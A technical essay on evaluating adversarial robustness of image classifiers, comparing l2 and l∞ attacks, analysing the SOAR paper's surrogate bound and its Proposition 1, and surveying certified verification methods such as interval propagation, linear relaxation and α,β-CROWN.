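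*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 150 iterations and the best of 10 random starts. Judged by robust accuracy, a step of a quarter of the radius was best or close to best for l2 attacks, while a tenth worked best on average for l∞. The settings in the table instead use a larger fraction of the radius for l∞ (a quarter) than for l2 (a fortieth). The best step depends on the network and the radius, so this doesn't prove that the l2 attack was weak, but the attack would be worth rerunning with a larger step.

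### APGD, which sets its own step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argue that with a fixed step size, the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength, because the loss usually levels off after a few iterations. In their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), the user sets only the number of iterations.

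APGD starts with a step size of twice the ball's radius, enough to cross the ball in one step. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD update, moves 75% of the way to the resulting point, adds 25% of the previous move as momentum, and projects again. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm either halves the step size or keeps it. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

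The step is halved under either of two conditions:

- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, that means 16 or fewer out of 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step, APGD resumes from the best point found so far. Early iterations therefore explore the set with long steps, and later ones use shorter steps to increase the loss near the best point found.

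Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness, giving every attack the same budget. With cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step version that most often did best. APGD was also the strongest attack most often on l2-trained networks. It is useful for comparing norms mainly because the same rule sets the step size in both balls, which avoids tuning two attacks separately and perhaps tuning one better than the other. APGD can still come closer to the maximum loss in one ball than in the other.

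### Starting each attack from the other's result

The l∞ ball lies inside the l2 ball of matched radius, so any perturbation the l∞ attack returns is a valid starting point for the l2 attack. If the l2 attack keeps its best iterate, including the start, its loss can't be lower than the l∞ attack's. Without this starting point, a weak l2 attack can find a lower loss than the l∞ attack, making the measured gap negative even though the true gap never is. Generating the start adds no computation, because the comparison needs the l∞ result anyway. It works best alongside random starts, since otherwise the l2 attack may only reach a local maximum near the l∞ result.

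We can also start the l∞ attack from the l2 solution, after clipping each of its coordinates to [−ε, ε]. Clipping moves pixel values towards the original image, so they stay in range. In the linear example from the previous section, with g = (3, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the l2 solution is (0.173, 0.058, 0.058, 0.058). Clipping the first coordinate to 0.1 leaves a rise of 0.473, and two sign steps of 0.025 then reach the cube's maximum of 0.600. On a real network, the l2 attack may have found a region of high loss that the l∞ attack missed, and part of that region may lie inside the cube.

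Croce and Hein used a similar idea within a single norm. Their l1 attack runs 30% of its iterations in a ball of three times the target radius, 30% in one of twice the radius, and the last 40% in the target ball, projecting onto the smaller ball each time the radius shrinks. The points with the highest loss probably lie on thin faces of the l1 ball, which are hard to reach from within but sit in the interior of a larger ball. Nobody appears to have published a test of the l2-to-l∞ version, but it requires only one extra run of the l∞ attack.

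### Where l2 and l∞ adversarial examples fall

How much clipping removes depends on how far l2 perturbations extend outside the l∞ cube. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network and 20 iterations of PGD. They gave the two balls equal volume, with radii of 0.031 for l∞ and 0.83 for l2. Neither ball contains the other, because this l2 radius is larger than 0.031 but only about half the matched radius of 1.72, at which the l2 ball would just contain the cube.

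| Attack | Network | Average l∞ norm | Average l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 PGD | Undefended | 0.075 | 0.83 |
| l2 PGD | Trained on l∞ attacks | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| l∞ PGD | Undefended | 0.031 | 1.40 |
| l∞ PGD | Trained on l2 attacks | 0.031 | 1.64 |

None of the l2 perturbations lay in the l∞ ball, before or after training, but a single coordinate over the limit is enough to put a perturbation outside. Even a random Gaussian perturbation of length 0.83 would have a largest coordinate of about 0.056, which is over the limit. The increase in the largest coordinate from 0.075 to 0.20 is more informative. After l∞ training, the l2 attack concentrated much more of the perturbation in a few pixel values, which fits the sparser gradients that such training produces and suggests a looser l2 surrogate bound.

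The l∞ perturbations all reached the limit of 0.031, but a single coordinate at the limit is enough for that. If every coordinate were at the limit, the l2 norm would be 1.72. The average on the undefended network was 1.40, so many coordinates were below the limit. Counting the coordinates at the limit is a better way to check whether an l∞ attack has used its budget than looking at the l∞ norm.

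PGD tends to push perturbations to the boundary, so in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the shortest l2 perturbation that changes the label. On the undefended network, 70% of the adversarial examples it found were inside both balls. After l∞ adversarial training, only 29% were, and the other 71% were outside the l∞ ball but still inside the l2 ball. They add that the examples stayed at about the same l2 distance from the original image; training had mostly changed their direction.

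Araujo and colleagues explain the difference between the norms by noting that two balls of equal volume barely overlap in high dimensions. For these radii, the overlap is less than one part in 10²⁵ of the l∞ cube's volume. Yet 70% of the Carlini–Wagner examples on the undefended network fell in the overlap, which is another reason not to judge the bound by volume.

PGD in the l∞ ball cut the l∞-trained network's accuracy to 43%, so more than half of the images had an error inside the cube. This is consistent with the 71% because the Carlini–Wagner attack selects a closer error outside the cube over a more distant one inside it. l2 PGD cut the same network's accuracy further, to 37%, with about half the matched radius. The full l2 ball used for the surrogate bound contains all of those errors and possibly more.

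## The published measurement on a CIFAR-10 network

The only published comparison of the losses found in the l2 and l∞ balls seems to be in an appendix to the SOAR paper, which Ma, Faghri and colleagues first posted in April 2020 as *Adversarial Robustness through Regularization* and revised in February 2021. SOAR (second-order adversarial regularizer) is an alternative to adversarial training. It adds a penalty to the loss, computed from the loss's slope and curvature near each image, instead of running a multi-step attack on every image.

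The penalty comes from a series of replacements, and swapping the l∞ cube for an l2 ball is only one of them. We need to know all of them to understand what the measurement tested.

### From the Taylor expansion to a matrix norm

The chain starts with the quadratic approximation of the loss that section 2 described, L + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. Ma and colleagues fold the slope and the curvature into one matrix with an extra row and column:

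M = [ H  g ; gᵀ  1 ].

(They call this matrix H. It is M here because H already stands for the Hessian.) If δ′ is the perturbation with a 1 appended as its last coordinate, multiplying out gives δ′ᵀMδ′ = δᵀHδ + 2gᵀδ + 1. The approximation is therefore exactly

L + ½ δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½.

Next comes the l2 relaxation. Every δ in the cube has a squared length of at most dε², so δ′ has a squared length of at most dε² + 1. A symmetric matrix can't make δ′ᵀMδ′ larger than its spectral norm ‖M‖₂ (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) times the squared length of δ′. The maximum of the approximation over the cube is therefore at most

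L + ½(dε² + 1)‖M‖₂ − ½.

This bound is looser than the maximum over the matched l2 ball because it also lets the last coordinate of δ′ vary, when it should stay at 1. If the loss is flat, g and H are zero and no perturbation can change the loss. But M still has a 1 in its corner and a spectral norm of 1, so the formula allows a rise of dε²/2, which is 1.51 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The corner entry could be any number a if the formula subtracted a/2 at the end, and a = 0 would give the correct bound for a flat loss.

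The spectral norm would take several rounds of the power method to compute, so Ma and colleagues replace it with the Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. For a general matrix of this size, it could be 55 times the spectral norm. For cross-entropy on a ReLU network with ten classes, the curvature comes only from the ten scores, so H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues and M at most ten. The Frobenius norm is then at most √10 ≈ 3.2 times the spectral norm.

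### Estimating the norm during training

Like H, M is too large to write out at every update, but random vectors can estimate its Frobenius norm. If z is a vector of d + 1 independent standard Gaussian numbers, the average of ‖Mz‖₂² over many draws is ‖M‖_F². Ma and colleagues use the average of ‖Mz‖₂, without the square, and their Proposition 1 states the resulting bound:

max over the cube of the approximation ≤ L + ½(dε² + 1)·E‖Mz‖₂ − ½.

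Here E denotes the average over z. Dropping the square matters for the proof, as the last part of the derivation shows.

Computing Mz takes only gradients. Split z into its first d coordinates, u, and its last one, s. The first d coordinates of Mz are Hu + s·g, and the last is gᵀu + s. A finite difference supplies the only term with second derivatives:

Hu ≈ [g(x + hu) − g(x)] / h,

for a small step h. Two gradients with respect to the input are enough for one estimate, although the optimiser then has to differentiate through them to update the network's parameters.

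Cross-entropy is nearly flat where the network classifies an image correctly with high confidence, so g and H are close to zero there, however the loss behaves further away. With two classes and a margin of −15, for example, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A penalty computed at such a point gives the optimiser almost nothing to reduce, and a network could keep it low by being very confident. Ma and colleagues therefore compute the objective at a nearby point x′, found with a one-step attack, where the loss is more likely to have some slope.

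Because of this shift, the l2 bound may not be an upper bound on the l∞ adversarial loss. The matched ball only just contains the cube, so moving its centre from x to x′ leaves part of the cube outside. A bound on the loss over the moved ball may therefore not hold for some perturbations that the attacker is allowed to use.

### A gap in Proposition 1

The proof of Proposition 1 treats E‖Mz‖₂ as equal to ‖M‖_F (the paper's equation 14), but the equality holds only for the squares, E‖Mz‖₂² = ‖M‖_F². An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so E‖Mz‖₂ is at most ‖M‖_F and usually smaller, which is the wrong direction for an upper bound.

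The flat loss shows the failure most simply. The only non-zero entry of M is the 1 in the corner, so ‖Mz‖₂ is the absolute value of a single Gaussian number, whose average is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The printed bound is then

L + 0.40(dε² + 1) − 0.5,

which is below L whenever dε² is less than √(π/2) − 1, or about 0.25. On CIFAR-10 this happens for ε up to about 2.3/255. At ε = 2/255, the supposed upper bound on a constant is about 0.026 lower than the constant.

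At the usual ε of 8/255, dε² is 3.02 and the flat loss satisfies the printed bound, but other functions violate it. For example, suppose each coordinate of the gradient g is +ε or −ε, and the loss rises by t + ½t², where t = gᵀδ. The attacker's best choice is δ = ε·sign(g), which gives t = dε² = 3.02. The loss then rises by 7.59, while the bound allows a rise of only 5.96.

The repair is a constant factor. Whatever M is, the length of Mz is at least its component along the top eigenvector, and the absolute value of that component averages √(2/π)‖M‖₂. So

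‖M‖₂ ≤ √(π/2)·E‖Mz‖₂,

and multiplying the expectation in Proposition 1 by √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 makes the bound valid. This argument doesn't need the Frobenius norm at all. In the last example the corrected bound is exactly 7.59, so no smaller constant would work for every function at this ε.

The error probably had little effect on training, where it amounts to making the penalty's weight a fifth too small. It matters more if someone treats the objective's value as a guarantee.

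### Which replacement the attacks tested

The table lists the whole chain, plus the clipping at 10 that Ma and colleagues used during training, apparently to stop the penalty from growing very large.

| Replacement | Effect on the value |
|---|---|
| True loss → quadratic approximation | Can raise or lower it |
| l∞ ball → l2 ball of matched radius | Never lowers it |
| Last coordinate fixed at 1 → free to vary | Never lowers it |
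| Spectral norm → Frobenius norm | Never lowers it |
| Frobenius norm → E‖Mz‖₂ | Never raises it; lowers the norm by up to 20% |
| Exact Hessian → finite difference | Can raise or lower it |
| Original image → one-step attack point | Can raise or lower it |
| Penalty → penalty clipped at 10 | Never raises it |

The two-norm test concerns only the second row, and even there it differs slightly from the derivation. The attacks searched both balls for high values of the network's real loss, whereas the derivation swaps the balls after replacing the loss with a quadratic. The test is the right comparison for the l2 surrogate bound, but it doesn't measure how much the swap raises the maximum of the quadratic that SOAR uses. If curvature is concentrated on a few pixel values, the swap could raise that maximum greatly while the real loss levels off well before the edge of the ball.

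### The measurement

Ma and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network before and after SOAR training. They used the PGD settings from the previous section, with 20 steps in the l∞ ball and 100 in the l2 ball of matched radius. They report the mean cross-entropy each attack reached. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| | Before SOAR training | After SOAR training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, l∞ PGD | 76.03 | 7.0 |
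| Mean loss, l2 PGD | 112.10 | 20.15 |
| Measured gap (difference) | 36.1 | 13.2 |
| Ratio of the two losses | 1.47 | 2.88 |

SOAR training made the bound tighter as measured by the difference between the l2 and l∞ losses, because the measured gap fell by almost two thirds. It made the bound looser as measured by their ratio, because the l2 loss went from about one and a half times the l∞ loss to almost three times. Both descriptions are correct, because the l2 loss fell by more than the l∞ loss in absolute terms (92 against 69) but by less in relative terms (82% against 91%).

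The difference alone is a poor guide because it depends on the scale of the network's scores. Dividing all of the first network's scores by ten would not change the label it gives any image under any perturbation. But because a large loss is nearly equal to the margin, the two mean losses would fall to roughly 7.6 and 11.2, and the measured gap to 3.6. The gap would shrink far more than it did with SOAR training, with no effect on robustness. The ratio of the losses would stay near 1.47.

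The ratio has the opposite weakness, since it can be large even when the gap is too small to matter. If the attacks had found an l∞ loss of 0.01 and an l2 loss of 0.03, the ratio would be 3, but the bound would still be close enough for any practical purpose. For the trained network, however, the measured gap of 13.2 is nearly twice the l∞ loss, so an optimiser that used the l2 loss would mostly be reducing loss that the l∞ attack never found.

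With ten classes, any cross-entropy loss above 2.3 guarantees a wrong label. An image with losses near the first network's averages is therefore misclassified under both attacks, even though the losses differ by about 36 units. The same is true after training for an image with losses near the averages of 7.0 and 20.15. The measured gap is a difference in cross-entropy, and it could be large even if the two attacks fooled the network on exactly the same images.

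### Comparing the ratios with the simple models

A ratio of 1.47 needs no special explanation. It falls between the norm ratio of 1.25 for a linear function with Gaussian slopes and the factor of 1.57 for curvature along a single Gaussian direction. This agreement may be luck, because neither formula should be accurate for an ordinary network at this radius.

If the loss were linear, a ratio of 2.88 would require gradients much more uneven than Gaussian ones, with a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.65. Training that penalises the loss's slope and curvature might produce such gradients, though nobody seems to have measured them for SOAR. The shape of cross-entropy could also account for part of the ratio, since it exaggerates the l2 ball's advantage on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The l∞ attack may also have been less effective on the trained network than on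 the original one, in which case the ratio partly reflects the attack's weakness.

### What the appendix leaves out

Ma and colleagues call the result preliminary, which fits the details they leave out. The most basic is the clean loss, the mean loss without any perturbation. It cancels out of the difference, but it has to be subtracted from both losses before their ratio can be compared with the formulas for linear and quadratic functions, which use increases in loss. If the trained network's clean loss were 0.5, the ratio of the increases would be 3.02, and at a clean loss of 1.0 it would be 3.19. Subtracting the clean loss can therefore only make the bound look looser. For the first network it hardly matters, because any plausible clean loss is tiny compared with 76.

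The spread across images matters more. A mean of 7.0 could come from a network on which every image reaches a loss of 7, or from one on which nine images in ten stay near zero and the tenth reaches 70. The l∞ attack fools the first network every time and the second only a tenth of the time. Similarly, the gap could mean that the l2 ball adds about 13 units to every image, or 130 units to one in ten. In the second case the bound would be tight for most of the data, and a median would have shown this. The ratio of the means also gives most weight to the images with the highest losses, so it may be very different from the ratio on a typical image.

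The appendix doesn't report repeated runs either, so readers can't tell how much the numbers would change with another random start or training run. Only one network was measured before and after, so even the direction of the change in the ratio could be particular to that run. The two attacks' different step sizes and iteration counts could also have widened or narrowed the measured gap.

The measurement is still useful because it used the right radius, applied the same loss to the same network, and gave a result far from zero. Later in the paper, Ma and colleagues mention a loose bound as a possible reason their network did so much worse against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that includes APGD. Their measurement is consistent with that explanation, but it can't distinguish looseness in the swap from looseness, or outright failure, elsewhere in the chain.

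### The objective fell below the loss it was meant to bound

Another appendix table in the SOAR paper shows that the training objective fell from 10.58 to about 1.57. These values are surprisingly low compared with the attack results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR training objective | 10.58 | about 1.57 |
| Mean loss, l∞ PGD | 76.03 | 7.0 |
| Mean loss, l2 PGD | 112.10 | 20.15 |

An upper bound on the l∞ adversarial loss must be at least as high as any loss that an l∞ attack finds. If that holds for each image, it holds for the mean. But PGD in the cube found a mean loss seven times the objective before training and more than four times afterwards. So the objective that SOAR minimised was not an upper bound on the network's real loss, at least if both tables describe similar images. A stronger attack could only make the discrepancy larger.

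Clipping may explain the first column. If the cap of 10 applied to the penalty, the objective of 10.58 looks very much like a penalty of 10 plus a loss of 0.58. In that case, we can't tell from the objective how large the unclipped penalty was, and it might have been above 76.

The second column is harder to explain this way. If the cap applied to each image separately, an average of 1.57 means that at most about 16% of images were at the cap. Those images could still matter, because they might be the ones that give PGD its highest losses, and their unclipped penalties might be very large. But once an image's penalty reaches the cap, it has no gradient, so training can't use it to make that image more robust.

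The tables may also use different data. People usually record a training objective on training images and run attacks on test images, and a network can be much more robust on the images it trained on. If this were the whole explanation, the mean adversarial loss would be below 1.57 on the training images and above 7.0 on the test images. Overfitting of that size isn't impossible. Running PGD on the training images would settle the question, but the appendix doesn't report such a run.

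The formula suggests that SOAR was measuring little slope or curvature by the end. The 1 in the corner of M keeps the penalty from reaching zero, so at ε = 8/255 the printed bound is 1.11 even for a flat loss of zero. If the reported objective follows that formula at the full radius, only about 0.46 of the 1.57 is left for the loss at x′ and the slope and curvature measured around it. The loss would have been almost flat by SOAR's measurement at x′, while 20 steps of PGD raised it to an average of 7.0.

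This discrepancy deserves more attention than the measured gap. The gap of 13.2 suggests that the objective overestimates the adversarial loss over the l∞ ball, but an objective of 1.57 underestimates it. Switching to the l2 ball can only raise the value, so the shortfall must come from one of the replacements that can lower it. The quadratic approximation is the most likely cause, since it describes the loss near x′ and the attack can move well beyond that region. The missing factor of 1.25 in Proposition 1 is far too small to explain the shortfall.

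### Later work on neighbouring questions

No later paper appears to have repeated the test by measuring classification losses from both attacks at the matched radius. Some later work examines other parts of the chain.

*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) finds the perturbation that maximises a quadratic model of the loss, then trains the network on the perturbed image. An inequality bounds the gap between this perturbation's loss and that of the best perturbation, depending on the strength of the attack and how regular the network is. This is consistent with the SOAR figures, in which a quadratic model seems to have missed most of the loss that PGD found. It also means that a quadratic model is most reliable on networks that are already robust and least reliable at the start of training.

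You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, avoid the Taylor error by expanding the loss in a different variable. They treat cross-entropy as a function of the network's scores f, where its curvature has a known limit: the spectral norm of the Hessian is never more than ½. For any perturbation, with Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x),

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + Δᵀ∇_f L + ¼‖Δ‖₂².

This is a true upper bound, and it keeps the same norm and radius. But it bounds the loss only at one particular δ, which an attack still has to find. If the attack misses the worst perturbation, the loss there may exceed the bound.

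The bound can also be quite loose. With two classes and a margin of −5, a perturbation that raises the margin by 4, split evenly between the two scores, gives a true loss of 0.31 and a bound of 2.03. You and Lee observe that their bound produces larger gradients than the ordinary adversarial loss and is too pessimistic once the network is robust, so one version of their method starts with the bound and gradually shifts to the ordinary loss by the end of training. They report better robustness when they add the bound to existing fast training methods, so a loose bound can be useful early in training.

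The closest study to a repeat of this measurement is from neuroscience. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, studied networks that predict how small regions of the human visual cortex respond to an image. They attacked these predictions with an l∞ limit of 3/255 and an l2 limit of 5, on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The smallest l2 ball that contains the l∞ cube has a radius of 4.56, so the radius they used is about 10% larger than necessary. They chose the two limits using ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d‖δ‖∞, the same inequality that gives the l2 surrogate bound.

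The results of the two attacks had a correlation of 0.97 across models, people and brain regions. Correlation ignores scale, so this doesn't show that the choice of ball hardly matters. If the l2 attack had changed every prediction by three times as much as the l∞ attack, the correlation would have been perfect and the bound would have been loose by a factor of three. McNeal and Ratan Murty don't report the difference or the ratio. They measured the change in a predicted brain response, which is a linear readout of the network's features, so the flat and steep parts of cross-entropy don't affect their results.

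Their results on adversarially trained networks can't be subtracted directly either, because they ran the l2 attacks on networks trained against l2 perturbations and the l∞ attacks on networks trained against l∞ perturbations. A tightness test has to run both attacks on the same network, as Ma and colleagues did.

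## What a pair of attack results can prove about the gap

The SOAR losses of 7.0 and 20.15 are both lower bounds, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on anything. Write A∞ and A₂ for the losses that the l∞ and l2 attacks find, L∞ and L₂ for the exact adversarial losses over the two balls, and U∞ and U₂ for certified bounds. Then

A∞ ≤ L∞ ≤ U∞ and A₂ ≤ L₂ ≤ U₂,

and the measured gap splits into three parts:

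A₂ − A∞ = (L₂ − L∞) + (L∞ − A∞) − (L₂ − A₂).

The measured gap equals the true gap, plus the loss that the l∞ attack missed, minus the loss that the l2 attack missed. Neither missed amount is known, so the measured gap can be larger or smaller than the true gap.

The linear function with slopes (3, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1 shows both errors. Its largest rise is 0.600 over the cube and 0.693 over the ball, so the true gap is 0.093. The table gives the results when an attack moves in the right direction but runs out of iterations.

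| l∞ attack | l2 attack | A∞ | A₂ | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes | Finishes | 0.600 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Finishes | Stops at 87% of the radius | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Stops at half the radius | Finishes | 0.300 | 0.693 | 0.393 |
| Stops at half the radius | Stops at half the radius | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.046 |

Stopping the l2 attack slightly early hides the gap completely, and stopping the l∞ attack halfway makes it look four times as large. A better l2 attack raises the measured gap and a better l∞ attack lowers it, so more computation doesn't change it in a predictable direction. Attacks on real networks can also fail for reasons other than too few iterations.

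### Two inequalities that do hold

Replacing one of the two attacks with a certificate gives a valid bound on the true gap. L₂ is at least A₂ and L∞ is at most U∞, which gives a lower limit. L₂ is at most U₂ and L∞ is at least A∞, which gives an upper limit:

A₂ − U∞ ≤ L₂ − L∞ ≤ U₂ − A∞.

We therefore need an l2 attack and an l∞ certificate to prove that the l2 surrogate bound is loose, and an l∞ attack and an l2 certificate to prove that it is tight.

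The measured gap always lies between these two limits, so it is a reasonable estimate of the true gap if the limits are close together. The distance between them is (U∞ − A∞) + (U₂ − A₂), the total uncertainty about the two adversarial losses.

Nobody seems to have published certificates for the SOAR network, but any l∞ certificate U∞ below 20.15 would prove that the l2 bound is at least somewhat loose. If U∞ were 15, for example, the true gap would be at least 20.15 − 15 = 5.15, and the l2 loss would be at least 1.34 times the l∞ loss. If U∞ were 30, the lower limit on the gap would be −9.85, which proves nothing because the true gap is never negative.

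A certificate alone can't prove the bound tight on this network. U₂ is at least 20.15, the loss the l2 attack found, so with A∞ at 7.0, the upper limit on the gap can't fall below 13.15 without a stronger l∞ attack.

The inequalities hold for each image, so they also hold for averages over the same images, but applying them before averaging can give a stronger bound. Suppose A₂ − U∞ is 10 on one image and −6 on another. Averaging these values shows only that the mean gap is at least 2. But the gap is never negative, so it is at least 10 on the first image and at least 0 on the second, which makes the mean gap at least 5.

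### A free check, and why passing it means little

If A₂ is below A∞ on any image, the l2 attack has certainly failed on that image, because the l∞ attack found a better perturbation that also lies in the l2 ball. This check requires no further computation.

A poor l2 attack can still pass, because it can fall short of L₂ by as much as L₂ − A∞. This margin grows with the true gap and with the weakness of the l∞ attack. In the linear example, an l2 attack passes if it finds 87% of the possible rise, but 43% is enough if the l∞ attack has stopped halfway. The l2 attack on the trained SOAR network would have passed with a mean loss of 7.0, about a third of the loss it found.

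Mean losses can also pass the check when individual images fail it, so the check should compare the two losses image by image. An l2 attack that starts from the l∞ attack's result always passes, so anyone who uses that start should run the check on separate random starts.

### From a bound on the scores to a bound on the loss

Certificates usually limit a network's scores, so the inequalities need one more step to reach the loss. Suppose a verifier proves that, over the whole ball, wrong class k never leads the right class by more than m_k. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is then at most

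log(1 + e^(m₁) + … + e^(m₉)).

This formula takes the worst perturbation for each wrong class separately, whereas an attacker has to choose a single one. That adds at most log 9 ≈ 2.2 to the bound. So proving that no wrong class can lead by more than 12.8 is enough to certify that the loss on an image never exceeds 15. A tool that only returns yes or no can do this, since it can test a lead of 12.8 in the same way as a lead of zero.

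### Three ways to compute a certificate

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to compare the main methods. Let its output be

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with each input between −1 and 1. The l∞ ball is then a square with ε = 1, and the matched l2 radius is √2.

Interval bound propagation tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each layer's intervals by their centres μ and half-widths r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU applies to both ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

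In the example, each hidden unit receives an input between −2 and 2 and returns a value between 0 and 2, so the interval bound is f ≤ 4. The two units can't both reach 2, because one reaches it only when x₂ = 1 and the other only when x₂ = −1. Interval propagation doesn't account for this, and in a deep network the resulting error can grow from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the line z/2 + 1. Substituting this line for both units gives

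f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2,

and x₂ cancels. The bound over the square is 3.

In a deeper network, the calculation works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient. This leaves a linear function of the input with slopes a. Its largest rise is ε‖a‖₁ over the cube and √d·ε‖a‖₂ over the matched ball, so the method can give both U∞ and U₂. In the example, U₂ is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41.

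One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier. But the linear relaxations require bounds on every unit's input, and the simplest way to get tight bounds is to repeat the backward pass for each unit. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a software library that derives these relaxations automatically for many kinds of network.

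Exact verification considers each unit's on and off states separately. If both units in the example are on, f = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, f is also at most 2, and if both are off, f is 0. The exact maximum is therefore 2. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, so practical solvers use relaxed bounds to rule out many of them at once.

The exact maximum over the l2 ball is 2√2 ≈ 2.83, at x = (√2, 0), so the true gap is 0.83. The table shows how much of this gap each l∞ certificate could prove if the l2 attack found that maximum.

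| l∞ certificate | U∞ | A₂ − U∞ | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | −1.17 | Nothing |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | −0.17 | Nothing |
| Exact verification | 2 | 0.83 | The whole gap |

If the l∞ attack finds the maximum of 2, the l2 certificate of 3.41 means the gap is at most 1.41. So even with two hidden units and perfect attacks, linear relaxation cannot distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 1.41.

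### How loose certificates can be

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a better linear relaxation would solve this problem. It computed the tightest bound possible when each layer's nonlinearity has its own convex relaxation. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time.

One experiment searched for the largest l∞ radius within which no perturbation changes the label. A certificate gives a lower bound on this radius, and PGD gives an upper bound. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The ratio was below 1.5 on MNIST networks trained to make a linear-relaxation bound small, and between 1.5 and 2 on every CIFAR-10 network. These figures are medians over only ten images per dataset, and part of each gap could come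 from PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

Their other experiment bounded the error rate on the full MNIST test set and included an exact solver with a one-hour limit. The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

| Training | ε | PGD | Exact solver, lower | Exact solver, upper | Tightest relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
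| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On a linear-relaxation bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The tightest relaxation improved on the fast one, but on the first two networks its bound remained far above the exact solver's upper limit. On the adversarially trained network, even the exact solver could only narrow the error rate to between 16% and 34%. On the network trained for verification, the exact solver determined whether each image had an adversarial example, and PGD had missed about 7% of the images that did.

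Gowal and colleagues give one example of PGD missing an adversarial image. They attacked a handwritten eight with 200 PGD iterations from each of 10 random starts, using ε = 0.1, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ε-ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

Radii and error rates don't translate directly into losses, but the factors give a rough idea of what a SOAR certificate might achieve. A U∞ of 1.5 times the attack's loss of 7.0 would be 10.5, which would prove a gap of at least 9.65. A U∞ of five times the attack's loss would be 35, which is too high to prove any gap. To prove one, U∞ must be less than about 2.88 times the attack's loss.

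### What verifiers can handle now

Current verifiers combine fast linear relaxations with case-splitting on graphics processors, which gets them past the limit that Salman and colleagues found. In the main track of the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN's record on image classifiers depends heavily on how they were trained. Ladner and colleagues report its timeouts on a benchmark of six convolutional networks trained for certification. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran it on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on only about 1.3% of images for the two CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255, and on 14% for a wider network with ε = 2/255. The two networks with ε = 8/255 classified only about 57% of unperturbed images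 correctly.

Networks not trained for verification are harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers, which were trained mainly on PGD attacks, have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and their perturbation limit is 1/255. A network like SOAR's, with no training for verification and a limit of 8/255, would probably be difficult for current tools. But the question would be somewhat easier than usual, because a lead of 12.8 leaves more slack than a lead of zero.

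This progress mostly helps with U∞, since these benchmarks use l∞ perturbations. A verifier that accepts only boxes is no use for U₂ on CIFAR-10, because the matched l2 ball extends 1.74 along every axis and the smallest box around it contains every possible image. At this radius, a verifier has to handle the ball directly, as linear relaxation can. Proving the l2 surrogate bound loose is therefore currently more realistic than proving it tight.

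### Testing a bound against an attack in the same norm

If a training method computes a supposed upper bound on the adversarial loss, we can test it without a second norm. Any permitted perturbation with a higher loss disproves the bound. If the bound is valid, the exact loss lies between A∞ and U∞, so the bound is loose by at most U∞ − A∞.

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, ran this kind of test on their approximate robust upper bound, aRUB. aRUB treats each wrong class's lead over the right class as a linear function of the input, so it adds ε times the l1 norm of the lead's gradient to the current lead. It then puts these increased leads into the cross-entropy formula above.

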